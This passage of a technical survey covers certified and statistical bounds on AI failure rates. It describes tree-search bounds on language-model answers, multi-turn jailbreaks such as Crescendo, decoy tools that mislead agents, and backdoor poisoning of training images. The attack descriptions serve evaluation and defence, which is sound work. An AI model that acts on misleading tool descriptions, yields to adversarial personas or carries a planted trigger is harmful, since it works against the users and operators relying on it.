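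Measuring the sampled prompts more accurately still can't reveal failures on a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample. Two models could behave identically, except that one always fails on a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, the two models get the same scores, and any forecast based on those scores is the same for both. Yet over a million prompts, one model would have about 100 more failures than the other. If neither failed in the sample, the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.3% is also the same for both, but it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

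## Bounds on the answers of a language model or agent

When an evaluator samples one answer per prompt, the result depends on two random choices, the prompt and the model's answer. The answer varies because a language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes. Anyone who runs the model can read these probabilities, so an evaluator can sometimes calculate how likely an answer is instead of estimating it from samples.

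Certificates for image classifiers don't transfer easily to language models, because text has no natural measure of distance and a judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* avoids part of the problem by testing only tasks in which the first token is the whole answer, whereas a chatbot's reply can run to hundreds of tokens. It also covers only random typos and format changes, not changes chosen by an adversary. Another approach fixes the prompt, so that no distance is needed, and bounds the probability that the judge accepts the model's answer.

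### Searching the tree of possible answers

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, compute such bounds without sampling. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a token, and a special end token finishes an answer. The probability of any finished or unfinished answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

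μ(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

At each step, the program takes the likeliest answer it has not yet resolved. If that answer is unfinished, the program runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds the longer answers to its list. If the answer is finished, the judge accepts or rejects it. Let S be the total probability of the accepted answers so far and B that of the rejected ones. The true probability P of an acceptable answer then satisfies

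S ≤ P ≤ 1 − B

Counting every unresolved answer as unacceptable gives the lower bound, and counting them all as acceptable gives the upper bound. Both bounds hold after every step, so an evaluator can stop at any time.

Suppose someone asks the customer-service assistant to help forge a prescription, and the model has only five possible answers. To keep the example short, each phrase counts as one token.

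| Step | What the program does | Model runs so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expands the empty answer into "No" (0.70), "Sure" (0.20) and "Well" (0.10) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Expands "No", which always ends there; the judge accepts it | 2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 3 | Expands "Sure" into "Sure, copy this" (0.10) and "Sure, ask a doctor" (0.10) | 3 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 4 | Expands "Sure, copy this", which always ends there; the judge rejects it | 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
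| 5 | Expands "Sure, ask a doctor", which always ends there; the judge accepts it | 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 6 | Expands "Well" into "Well, no" (0.05) and "Well, copy this" (0.05) | 6 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 7 | Expands both, which always end there; the judge accepts the first and rejects the second | 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

After step 4, finished safe answers have a total probability of 0.70, finished bad answers 0.10 and unfinished answers 0.20, so the probability of a safe answer is between 0.70 and 0.90. When the unfinished answers are completed, 0.15 of their 0.20 is safe and 0.05 is bad, so the exact probability is 0.85. The calculation involves no randomness, so the result doesn't need a confidence level.

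Real models choose among as many as 150,000 tokens at each step, so the tree is too large to finish. The evaluator sets a tolerance and stops once no unresolved answer has a probability above it. With a tolerance of 0.06, the search in the example would stop after step 6. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among methods that expand one unfinished answer per model run, none reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs than expanding the likeliest answer first. Every such method has to expand all unfinished answers with a probability above the tolerance, and expanding the likeliest first expands only those, because an answer never becomes likelier as it gets longer.

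Another order can settle more prompts than likeliest-first without contradicting the theorem. In one test on 300 prompts, the likeliest-first rule left 143 undecided, while a rule that favours parts of the tree with known violations left 122 undecided but needed 30% more runs.

To save memory, the program also drops very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. The bounds stay valid, but a gap always remains between them. In the code experiments described below, the dropped probability averaged 2.4%, so on average the upper bound on the violation rate cannot fall below 2.4% with those settings.

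The judge must always give the same verdict on the same answer. For a judge that is itself a language model with random outputs, *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) extends the tree to include the judge's interpretation. The probability of a rejected answer is then the sum, over all answers, of each answer's probability times the probability that the judge rejects it.

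### Results for five open-weight models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with adversarial instructions, such as a persona that must never refuse.

In the privacy task, the prompt lists five names with email addresses, and the model has to supply a sixth address. The judge rejects any answer that contains one of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark marks as insecure, and a rule-based detector judges the result. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence, and a small classifier scores the result. Answers can have at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

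Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable answer is below 90%, and safe otherwise. Up to one in ten answers to a prompt certified as safe may therefore be unacceptable. For each task, the table shows how many of the 300 prompts the program certified as risky, certified as safe or left undecided.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
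|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's results on one task are weak evidence of its results on another. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but it had more than Qwen3-30B-A3B for code.

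Verifying a prompt took about 19 model runs and 3.5 seconds for privacy, 1,139 runs and 133 seconds for code, and 538 runs and 123 seconds for toxicity. Because the program handled 32 prompts at once, each task's 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes. A stricter tolerance requires many more runs. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126.

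For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues built a sampling verifier. It draws whole answers from the model and adds the exact probability of each new answer to S or B, so its bounds are also certain. Every draw takes one run per token, even when it repeats an earlier answer. On toxicity, the tree search certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the runs. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many with about two thirds of the runs. On privacy, the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

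The comparison leaves out the standard statistical test, which would often need less computation. If 7 of 10 sampled answers are toxic, the Clopper-Pearson method gives more than 99.99% confidence that the toxicity rate is above 10%. Ten answers of up to 32 tokens take at most 320 runs. The tree search averaged 595 runs on Gemma-3-12B, whose answers to these prompts were toxic at least 68% of the time on average. For prompts like these, the extra computation mainly removes sampling error.

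### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A bound for one prompt doesn't cover the next prompt. To get a wider guarantee, Wadhwa and colleagues treat the 300 prompts as random draws from all their combinations of requests and adversarial instructions, and apply the Clopper-Pearson method to the number certified as risky. With 95% confidence, at least 43% of the privacy combinations are risky for every model. The lower limit for code ranges from 27% to 46%, and for toxicity from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. (The paper's introduction gives 42% as a lower limit for all tasks, but the results support it only for privacy.)

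These intervals have no useful upper end, because open prompts might be risky too. Counting all open prompts as risky gives an upper bound. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 158 of the 300 prompts are risky or open, so at most about 58% of the combinations are risky, again with 95% confidence. Both results describe prompts that Wadhwa and colleagues built to provoke failures.

The same two-stage approach works for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain is too long for a tree search, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and bounded only the answer that follows each chain. Among chains containing a decision to refuse a toxic request, 3% to 6% led to an answer certified as risky. Among chains whose draft code passed the detector, the share was 22% for one model and 49% for another. In the cases they inspected, the draft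 stopped before the insecure line, so the answer did not necessarily depart from the draft.

### Where the tree search stops working

The search needs the model's token probabilities, so it suits developers and users of open-weight models but not outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's service. The verdicts are not perfectly repeatable, because the probabilities the software computes vary slightly from run to run. This variation may have contributed to differences of up to two prompts per category between two of the experiments.

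Long answers are a more serious obstacle. If the model gives each token in an answer a probability of 0.9, a 32-token answer has a probability of 3.4%, but a 200-token answer has a probability below one in a billion, which no practical tolerance would reach. The verdict on a model that always refuses, but in many different wordings, can therefore stay open. This happened with one of the reasoning models, where only one of the 301 chains that ended in a decision to refuse led to an answer certified as safe.

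The bounds also hold only for the sampling settings used in the calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues use temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens. In the forged prescription example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "No" from 0.70 to 0.91 and that of a safe answer from 0.85 to 0.95. The 90% rule would then classify the same model and prompt as safe instead of risky.

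### Bounds that can only show danger

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree but add up only the probabilities of the harmful answers they find, which gives a lower bound on the probability of harm. To find harmful answers quickly, they record the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers and use the difference between the two averages as the harmful direction. The search then prioritizes unfinished answers that are probable and whose internal activity points in that direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less of the total probability of harm, but the bound remains valid because each harmful answer found contributes its exact probability.

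In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and used a list of three forbidden terms to identify harmful answers. Limited to 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The tree search, with the same token limit, proved that the probability was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one answer in 2.4 million. If the true probability were that low, an evaluator would have to sample about 7 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was harmful.

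A lower bound on harm cannot show that a model is safe, because the unexplored answers might be harmful. In the example with five answers, the bound is zero after step 3 and 0.10 after step 4, although the true probability of a bad answer is 0.15 throughout. A bound near zero could mean that the model is safe or that the search missed the harmful answers. Showing safety requires a low upper bound on harm, which the search can establish only by finding acceptable answers that together account for most of the probability.

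Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on two models and two tasks, with 50 prompts for each combination and the same budget per prompt. Their own method certified 92 of the 200 cases as risky and 43 as safe. The method of Nazeri and colleagues certified 51 as risky and none as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues used their own implementation of the other method and a threshold of 10%, far above the tiny probabilities that Nazeri and colleagues set out to detect.

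### Conversations

An attacker who fails with one message can send another, and can adapt it to the model's reply. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, look for a guarantee against the worst such attacker. Let p be the lowest probability, over all safe states of the conversation and all permitted messages, that the next turn stays safe. The probability that k turns in a row stay safe is then at least

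pᵏ

With p = 0.95, the bound is 0.60 for ten turns and 0.36 for twenty. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, because a system whose turns are independent meets this one exactly.

The paper then proposes an assumption called safety persistence. It assumes that in every safe state, with probability at least β, the next turn stays safe and also keeps most of the conversation's distance from unsafe states. This gives a bound of βᵏ, which the paper presents as an improvement when β is larger than p. But by the paper's definitions β can't be larger than p, because staying safe while keeping that distance is only one way of staying safe. With the true values of both numbers, the assumption therefore doesn't improve on pᵏ, the bound from simple multiplication.

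The experiments also limit the attacker to changing at most five characters of a reference message, so the guarantee does not cover real attacks such as Crescendo, which leads a conversation step by step towards a harmful request. In tests, the models still stayed safe against Crescendo-style attacks at rates above the calculated bounds.

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) avoids the shrinking product by treating a whole conversation as one trial. The Clopper-Pearson bound then limits the harm rate per conversation, however many turns it has, but the guarantee covers an average over a stated distribution of conversations rather than the worst attacker.

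Wang and colleagues built these four distributions from 68 scenarios about cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons, each with one harmful target question. For each scenario, language models wrote 100 related but less harmful questions, and the researchers linked questions with similar meanings. One distribution picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak text. Two others follow the links from question to question, and one of these must end close to the target. The fourth adapts to the model's refusals. For each scenario and distribution, the researchers sampled 50 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether any answer was catastrophic.

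The table shows the medians of the lower and upper limits of the 95% intervals for the cybercrime scenarios, in per cent.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Linked questions ending near the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 30.9–59.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4–66.3 | 43.2–71.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 65.2–89.2 | 53.3–80.5 |
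| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 54.3–81.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks much safer in the first column than in the second, while DeepSeek-R1 does worse in the first. A certified rate therefore depends on both the model and the distribution. Testing only fifty conversations also limits how reassuring a result can be, because even with no failures the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.1%. At 95% confidence, about 14 of the 272 intervals for each model could miss the true rate.

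Wang and colleagues also ran the same questions as fixed five-question conversations, and they conclude that fixed sequences can significantly underestimate risk. In about 11% of the cases, their certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the rate from the fixed conversations. They describe the comparison as rough and counted only cases where the certified limit was higher. A gap this large was much more common when the questions were asked one at a time. Some models refused a harmful question on its own but answered it after a few related ones.

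Other evaluators can reuse such a design if they can state the distribution precisely. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for this. A short program describes how to generate the prompts, including the linked questions of Wang and colleagues. The system then draws independent samples and computes the Clopper-Pearson bounds.

### Agents that choose tools

An agent that can use outside tools, such as calendars or payment services, has to pick one for each request. In open registries, anyone can publish a tool and write its description, so strangers can influence the agent's choices. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) introduces LLMCert-T, which measures how often an agent still chooses well when others add misleading tools.

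In the agent under test, a search program selects the ten tools, out of 300, that best match a request, and a language model picks one of the ten. A second language model writes five decoy tools, then replaces them each round based on which tool the agent picked. A run lasts ten rounds and counts as a pass only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round. Rounds within a run influence one another, but each run starts over with a new request, so the runs are independent. From 1,000 runs, Yeon and colleagues compute a 95% upper bound on the probability of a pass.

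Without decoys, the lower bounds on how often the four tested models chose a suitable tool ranged from 69% to 75%. The table gives the upper bounds for one of these models, Llama-3.1 8B, after ten rounds, and the highest bound achieved by any of five defences.

| What the decoys do | No defence | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Add labels such as "[official]" to tools that don't do the job | 20% | 30% |
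| Crowd out suitable tools with near-duplicates | 20% | 45% |
| Request administrator rights | 65% | 82% |
| Contain warnings that provoke a refusal | 73% | 88% |
| Offer a related but different task | 75% | 80% |

Part of the drop to 20% comes from requiring ten good choices in a row, so a single round is a fairer comparison with the test without decoys. For the "[official]" decoys, the upper bound after one round is 50%, well below the 69% or more that the models reached without decoys. Putting a suitable tool among the ten in every round raised the ten-round bound only to 43%, so the agent often did not choose a suitable tool even when one was available.

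An upper bound on success has the same limitation as a lower bound on harm, since it can show that an agent is unreliable but not that it is reliable. A higher upper bound under a defence also does not prove that the defence works. In this case, the limitation comes from what Yeon and colleagues chose to report, because the same 1,000 runs would also give a lower bound on success. With so many runs, the two bounds would be only a few percentage points apart.

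Both bounds would apply only to this way of writing decoys. When the second model could not see the agent's choices, the bound for the "[official]" decoys was 37% instead of 20%. A more capable attacker might lower the bound below 20%. The four agents had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the numbers are a poor guide to today's strongest agents.

A developer can also leave the model uncertified and put a certified check between it and its actions. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) does this for agents that act on structured records, such as a risk score with a label for its source. Unlike free text, such records have a usable measure of how far one is from another. The score may be off by a stated amount, and the label may be one of a few plausible alternatives.

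Suppose a payment is allowed up to a risk score of 0.60 if the score comes from a credit check, but only up to 0.52 if it comes from a sanctions screen. The recorded score is 0.46 and is labeled as coming from a credit check, but the score may be off by 0.10 and the label may be wrong. If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below 0.60. If only the label is wrong, 0.46 is still below 0.52. But if both are wrong, the score could be 0.56 with a limit of 0.52, so the payment should not go through, even though it would have been approved based on separate certificates for score errors and label errors.

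CAGE instead checks the whole range of scores for every plausible label, and refers the payment to a person if any combination fails. Hostile text can still influence which action the model proposes, but the check never reads that text. The guarantee does not cover entirely fabricated records or errors larger than the stated limits.

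## Whether one guarantee can cover several kinds of robustness

CAGE covers a wrong score and a wrong label with a single check. Other researchers also look for guarantees that cover more than one kind of change. When they call a guarantee or a measure "unified", they can mean four different things:

| What is unified | Example claim about the road-sign classifier |
|---|---|
| Several perturbation sets | No permitted mix of dimming and rotation changes the answer on this photograph |
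| A population of inputs | A small alteration can change the answer on at most 1% of future photographs |
| Training and use | The answer stays the same even if someone altered 20 training images and this photograph |
| A ranking of systems | Classifier A is more robust than classifier B |

None of these claims implies all the others. A unified training method produces a network but no guarantee. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) combine several training methods in one framework. They find that some are redundant under certain assumptions, and that the best choice depends on the task, the metric and the validation data.

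### Several changes at once

Let m be the lead of "stop" over the next-best class on one photograph. Suppose that dimming the photograph by a share b and rotating it by r degrees gives

m = 1 − 2b − 0.06r

Dimming by 30% leaves a lead m of 0.4, and so does rotating by 10 degrees, so an evaluator could correctly certify the classifier against each change alone. Together, the two changes bring m to −0.2, and the classifier misreads the sign. On a plot of dimming against rotation, the permitted combinations fill a rectangle. The separate certificates cover only the two edges where one of the changes is zero, and the failure is at the corner where both are largest.

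For a joint certificate, a verifier can treat b and r as the inputs. The evaluator adds a fixed calculation before the network to turn b and r into the altered photograph, and the verifier bounds m over the whole rectangle of b and r values. With only two inputs, it can divide the rectangle into small tiles and verify each one separately. Rotation makes this harder because each pixel's value depends on the angle in a complicated way, and the verifier has to bound that value within every tile.

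Evaluators can also add separate bounds for two changes if one bound holds for every image the other change can produce. If dimming lowers the lead by at most 0.6 on any rotated version of the photograph, and a rotation of 5 degrees lowers it by at most 0.3, a lead of 1 stays at or above 0.1. A bound on dimming for the upright photograph alone would not be enough.

Distances add up in the same way, so two alterations of ℓ2 sizes 0.5 and 0.7 together stay within a ball of radius 1.2. But ordinary changes in lighting are very large by this measure. Brightening every value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.1 moves it by 5.5, whereas smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes certifies a radius of at most 1.9.

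If the changes arise by chance, evaluators can bound a failure rate instead. They could draw b and r uniformly from the rectangle, but in real use the two may be related, for example if cameras shake more at night. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* gives a way to carry a bound over from the simple distribution to the real one. In simplified notation,

real failure rate ≤ K × (failure rate under uniform draws) + q

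Here K is an upper bound on how many times more likely any combination is in practice than under uniform draws, and q is the probability that a real change falls outside the rectangle. With a uniform failure rate of 0.1%, K = 5 and q = 0.2%, the real rate is at most 0.7%. The bound loosens quickly as the number of changes grows. If each of ten independent quantities has some values that are twice as common as under uniform draws, K is 1,024.

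### From one photograph to a population

Hoeffding's inequality can turn certificates for single images into a bound for future images. Wadhwa and colleagues do something similar for language models, with a bound that covers both prompts and answers. Other methods start from a quantity defined for the whole population.

Mu and Lim bound the probability that the classifier is right on a random alteration of a random image, which they call Tower robustness. For each image, they run a binomial test on randomly altered copies to check that the classifier misreads at most a share κ of them. The test has an error rate of α. If a share P of images passes, Tower robustness is at least

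(1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α)

The experiments covered six training methods on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The best network had a lower bound of over 90.6%. The default settings of κ = α = 0.1 can't give a bound above 74%, even if every image passes, so the 90.6% figure must come from stricter settings.

The formula treats P as exact, but P is estimated from a sample of images. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error in P is at most about 1.5 points at 99% confidence. An evaluator could also skip the formula, because Tower robustness is accuracy on randomly altered images. They could alter each of the 10,000 images once, measure the model's accuracy on them and subtract 1.5 points to get a lower bound.

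Mu and Lim's method can combine proofs with sampling. Suppose 600 of 1,000 road-sign photographs have proofs of robustness, and on another 300 the classifier misreads at most 1% of random alterations. Tower robustness on these photographs is then at least 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 90%, before any allowance for sampling error. The combined figure does not show that only the 600 are known to be safe from an attacker.

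A bound on a whole population of images can still account for the worst-case alteration of each image. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) record the classifier's confidence on each sampled image and the distance to the nearest alteration that changes its answer. An evaluator then picks a confidence κ and a distance ρ. If no sampled image has a confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ, such images make up less than a small share ε of the population. Then, if at least a share p of the population reaches confidence κ, less than ε/p of those images have a distance below ρ.

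With ε = 0.0001, p = 0.01 and 99% confidence, the limit is 1% and the method needs 989,534 images. This count doesn't depend on image or network size, because each image contributes only two numbers. If the evaluator fixed a single pair of κ and ρ in advance, about 53,000 images would be enough to establish ε. The larger sample lets the evaluator choose the pair after seeing the results.

Blohm and colleagues ran an attack, projected gradient descent, on the large sample to find the nearest alteration that changes the answer. The attack can miss closer ones, so this guarantee covers only failures that the same attack would find. They also used a verifier, which gives a distance within which no alteration can change the answer. The verifier is much slower, so they used 31,635 images and accepted a limit of 5%. One run on a network with 1.7 million parameters took about four hours.

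In 211 of 230 runs, the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. Some of the 19 exceptions may come from the sampling. The method assumes independent draws from the real source of images, but Blohm and colleagues produced their samples by adding noise to a validation set. They prove a correction for such differences. If no set of images differs in probability by more than Λ between the two sources, the limit becomes

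(ε + Λ) / (p − Λ)

For the larger sample, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 makes it vacuous.

Li, Chen and Ho, in *GREAT Score* (2024), replace the real images with generated ones and estimate an average distance. They produce 500 images of known classes with a generative model and give each image the score

g = √(π/2) · max( p_right − p_next, 0 )

where p_right is the classifier's output for the right class and p_next is its highest output for any other class. The GREAT Score is the average of g. Li and colleagues present it as a certified lower bound on the average ℓ2 size of the smallest alteration that changes the answer. It assumes that the generated images represent the real ones.

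Sampling error is a smaller problem than the paper's theorem suggests. For 500 images and 95% confidence, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.80, which is larger than the score of any of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks tested in the paper (0.11 to 0.58 before calibration). Because g always lies between 0 and 1.25, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of only up to 0.08 for the same number of images and confidence level.

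The proof that the score is a lower bound has a gap. It relies on the fact that an average over Gaussian noise changes slowly when the centre of the noise moves. In GREAT Score the noise is the random input to the generator, whereas an attacker changes the pixels of the finished image. The bound can fail for classifiers that, like many, use a function called softmax to turn raw outputs into probabilities. Multiplying the raw outputs by a large constant before applying softmax leaves every classification unchanged, so the same attacks still work, but it pushes g towards 1.25 on every image the classifier gets right. A classifier with 95% accuracy could then score 1.19 even if alterations of size 0.1 always fooled it.

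### One score to rank different systems

GREAT Score may rank networks usefully even if it isn't a valid bound. Li and colleagues compared its ranking with that of RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on accuracy under attack. For the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, they report a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, though the scores they list give 0.62. The network in 13th place on the leaderboard had the second-highest GREAT Score, and the one in tenth place had the second-lowest. Part of the disagreement comes from using different images, since running the attack on generated images instead of the leaderboard's gave a correlation of only 0.73 with the leaderboard.

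Calibration raises the correlation between GREAT Score and the leaderboard to 0.90. To calibrate the score, Li and colleagues attack the generated images, then choose from about 200,000 candidates the output setting that makes the scores agree best with the attack results. Without calibration, computing the score takes between 1/800 and 1/2,000 as long as a standard attack. Calibration reduces the time saved because it requires attacks on every network. On ImageNet, the uncalibrated score had a correlation of 0.8, but with only five networks.

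The method needs only a system's outputs, so Li and colleagues could also score six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All six scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. To check this, they attacked one service, which still answered correctly for 66% of faces with glasses and 89% of faces without.

Even perfect measurements would not always give a single ranking. Suppose classifier A withstands alterations up to size 0.4 on every photograph, while classifier B withstands alterations up to 1.0 on half of the photographs and none on the rest. B has the higher average, 0.5 compared with 0.4. But against an attacker limited to size 0.3, A gets every photograph right and B only half. To combine dimming and rotation in one score, someone would also have to choose how many degrees of rotation count the same as a given percentage of dimming.

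### Tampering with both training and test data

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds altered examples to the training data and later uses a matching alteration to trigger a wrong answer. For example, the attacker could add training images of stop signs with a faint pattern, label them "speed limit", and then put the same pattern on a real stop sign. A certificate for a trained network doesn't cover this attack, because the attacker may have altered the data the network was trained on. A certificate against altered training data doesn't cover it either if the certificate assumes that the test image is unaltered.

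*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives certificates that cover changes to both the training set and the test image. Each certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same for any training set with at most R changed examples, combined with any test image within a distance ρ of the original.

One of its constructions uses Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training data into N parts and trains a separate network on each. Changing R examples can then affect at most R networks. At test time, the program makes copies of the image with added Gaussian noise, as in randomized smoothing, and returns the most common answer across all networks and copies.

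Suppose there are 100 networks, the noise has σ = 0.5 and "stop" gets 95% of the votes. The attacker changes 30 training images and alters the photograph by 0.5, which is one standard deviation of the noise:

- Changing only the training images can take away at most 30 points, which leaves 65%.
- Altering only the photograph can reduce the vote to 74%, by the smoothing formula.
- If the attacker does both, the 30 affected networks may all stop voting for "stop". The other 70 networks account for at least 65 of the original 95 points, so at least 92.9% of their own votes were for "stop". The altered photograph can reduce this share to 67.9%, and 67.9% of 70 is 47.5%.

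Each change alone leaves "stop" with a majority, but both together might not, so there is no joint certificate. With 20 changed training images instead of 30, the same calculation gives 56%, so the joint certificate holds.

Differential privacy extends this kind of calculation to other training methods. It measures how much a change to the input of a random procedure can shift the probabilities of its outcomes. For each number ε, the procedure's privacy profile δ(ε) is the smallest δ such that

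P(outcome on one input) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome on a changed input) + δ

for every outcome and every permitted change. If the noise added at test time has the profile δ_test, Deep Partition Aggregation and the noise together have the profile

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_test(ε)

More complicated training methods may have no such formula, but existing privacy software can combine the profiles numerically. The paper does this for DP-SGD, which trains on random batches of examples, limits the effect of each example and adds noise at every step. Its analysis certifies more than an earlier one, which did not properly account for the combined effect of several changed examples.

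These certificates apply to a whole training procedure and its vote, not to a single finished network. With DP-SGD, evaluators must train many networks to estimate the vote. They also have to check R + 1 cases, one for each way of dividing R changes between added and removed examples. The experiments use only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

The limit on the test image also excludes many practical triggers. Changing one colour pixel from black to white moves an image by 1.73, so a radius of 0.5 does not cover even a one-pixel sticker. The formula for Deep Partition Aggregation works with other kinds of test-time randomness, such as hiding random parts of the image, which might suit stickers better.

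### Why the family of changes needs a limit

No useful classifier can be robust around every possible image. A long series of tiny changes can turn a photograph of a stop sign into one of a yield sign. If no tiny change ever altered the classifier's answer, both photographs would get the same answer. Blohm and colleagues point out that such a classifier would have to give every input the same answer, so they bound robustness only for confident predictions.

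Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a related argument about distributions of tasks. It has three premises:

1. A claim about a system allows it to fail on at most a share δ of the tasks from a stated source.
2. The system fails on at least one possible task.
3. The source may shift in any direction by an amount η, and η is larger than δ.

The new source can then draw from the old one with probability 1 − η and produce the failing task with probability η. The system fails on at least a fraction η of the new tasks, so the claim is false. For example, a road-sign classifier that is allowed to fail on 1% of photographs exceeds this limit if one photograph it misreads comes to make up 2% of its inputs.

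Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small shifts are enough, but the proof requires a shift larger than the allowed failure rate. The same arithmetic gives a guarantee against smaller shifts. If the classifier now fails on 0.2% of photographs, a shift of up to 0.8 percentage points can't raise its failure rate above 1%. This holds even for kinds of photographs that nobody anticipated, so a guarantee can limit the size of a shift instead of describing what changes.

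If the third premise allows every source, the worst source is the one that always produces the task on which the system does worst. Majumdar proves this for finite sets of tasks. A guarantee over every source must therefore hold for every task, so a single failing task rules it out.

This argument adds little to the requirement that a claim state which changes it covers, because Majumdar's own definition of robustness already includes a specified family of changes. It also does not show that the family has to be small.

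A stated family of changes may be the wrong one, and estimating it from data can fail. In *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?*, Rajput (2026) studies a simple linear model whose training penalises sensitivity to chosen kinds of change. If the penalty covers dimming but not rotation, strengthening it reduces only the sensitivity to dimming. Rajput then estimated the relevant changes from samples and removed the corresponding directions from the data before training a classifier. This improved accuracy in all six tests on rotated pictures of clothing but reduced it in all six tests on motion-sensor data, because there the removed directions also carried information that the classifier needed.

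## Assumptions about deployment, independence and the judge

Three assumptions are needed to conclude from the assistant's 520 harmless answers, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is at most 0.57%. Customers' messages must come from the same source as the test prompts, the prompts must be drawn independently from that source, and the judge must flag every harmful answer.

### When deployment differs from the test

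Passing every test prompt does not by itself put an upper bound on a system's failure rate in use. As Kaur points out, all the failures could lie among inputs that the test source almost never produces but customers send almost all the time. An assistant could pass 520 prompts in English and still fail on every message in Welsh.

To carry the bound over, evaluators have to assume something about how far apart the two sources are. A common measure is the total variation distance between the test distribution T and the deployment distribution D:

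TV(T, D) = the largest value of |T(A) − D(A)| over all sets A of messages

If the distance is 0.05, no kind of message differs in frequency between the two sources by more than 5 percentage points. This includes the messages that lead to harmful answers, so

failure rate in use ≤ 0.57% + 5% = 5.57%, or about 5.6%

More testing barely helps, since even a million prompts without a failure would leave the bound just above 5%. A tiny shift is enough to greatly weaken a guarantee about rare failures. For example, a shift of 0.01 percentage points raises a limit of 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000.

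The distance is very hard to check. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that a small sample from deployment can't establish a limit on it unless something restricts the possible distributions. Almost every message is unique, so two samples share almost no messages whether their sources are identical or completely different. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a weaker distance that evaluators can estimate from unlabelled samples. But this distance is never larger than total variation, so a small value does not rule out a large shift.

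Distributionally robust bounds make the assumption explicit. The evaluator names a set of possible deployment distributions and bounds the failure rate under the worst of them. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, do this for any system, using the Hellinger distance H:

H² = ½ Σ ( √T(x) − √D(x) )²

If the failure rate on the test distribution is e and H is at most ρ, their bound on the failure rate in use simplifies to

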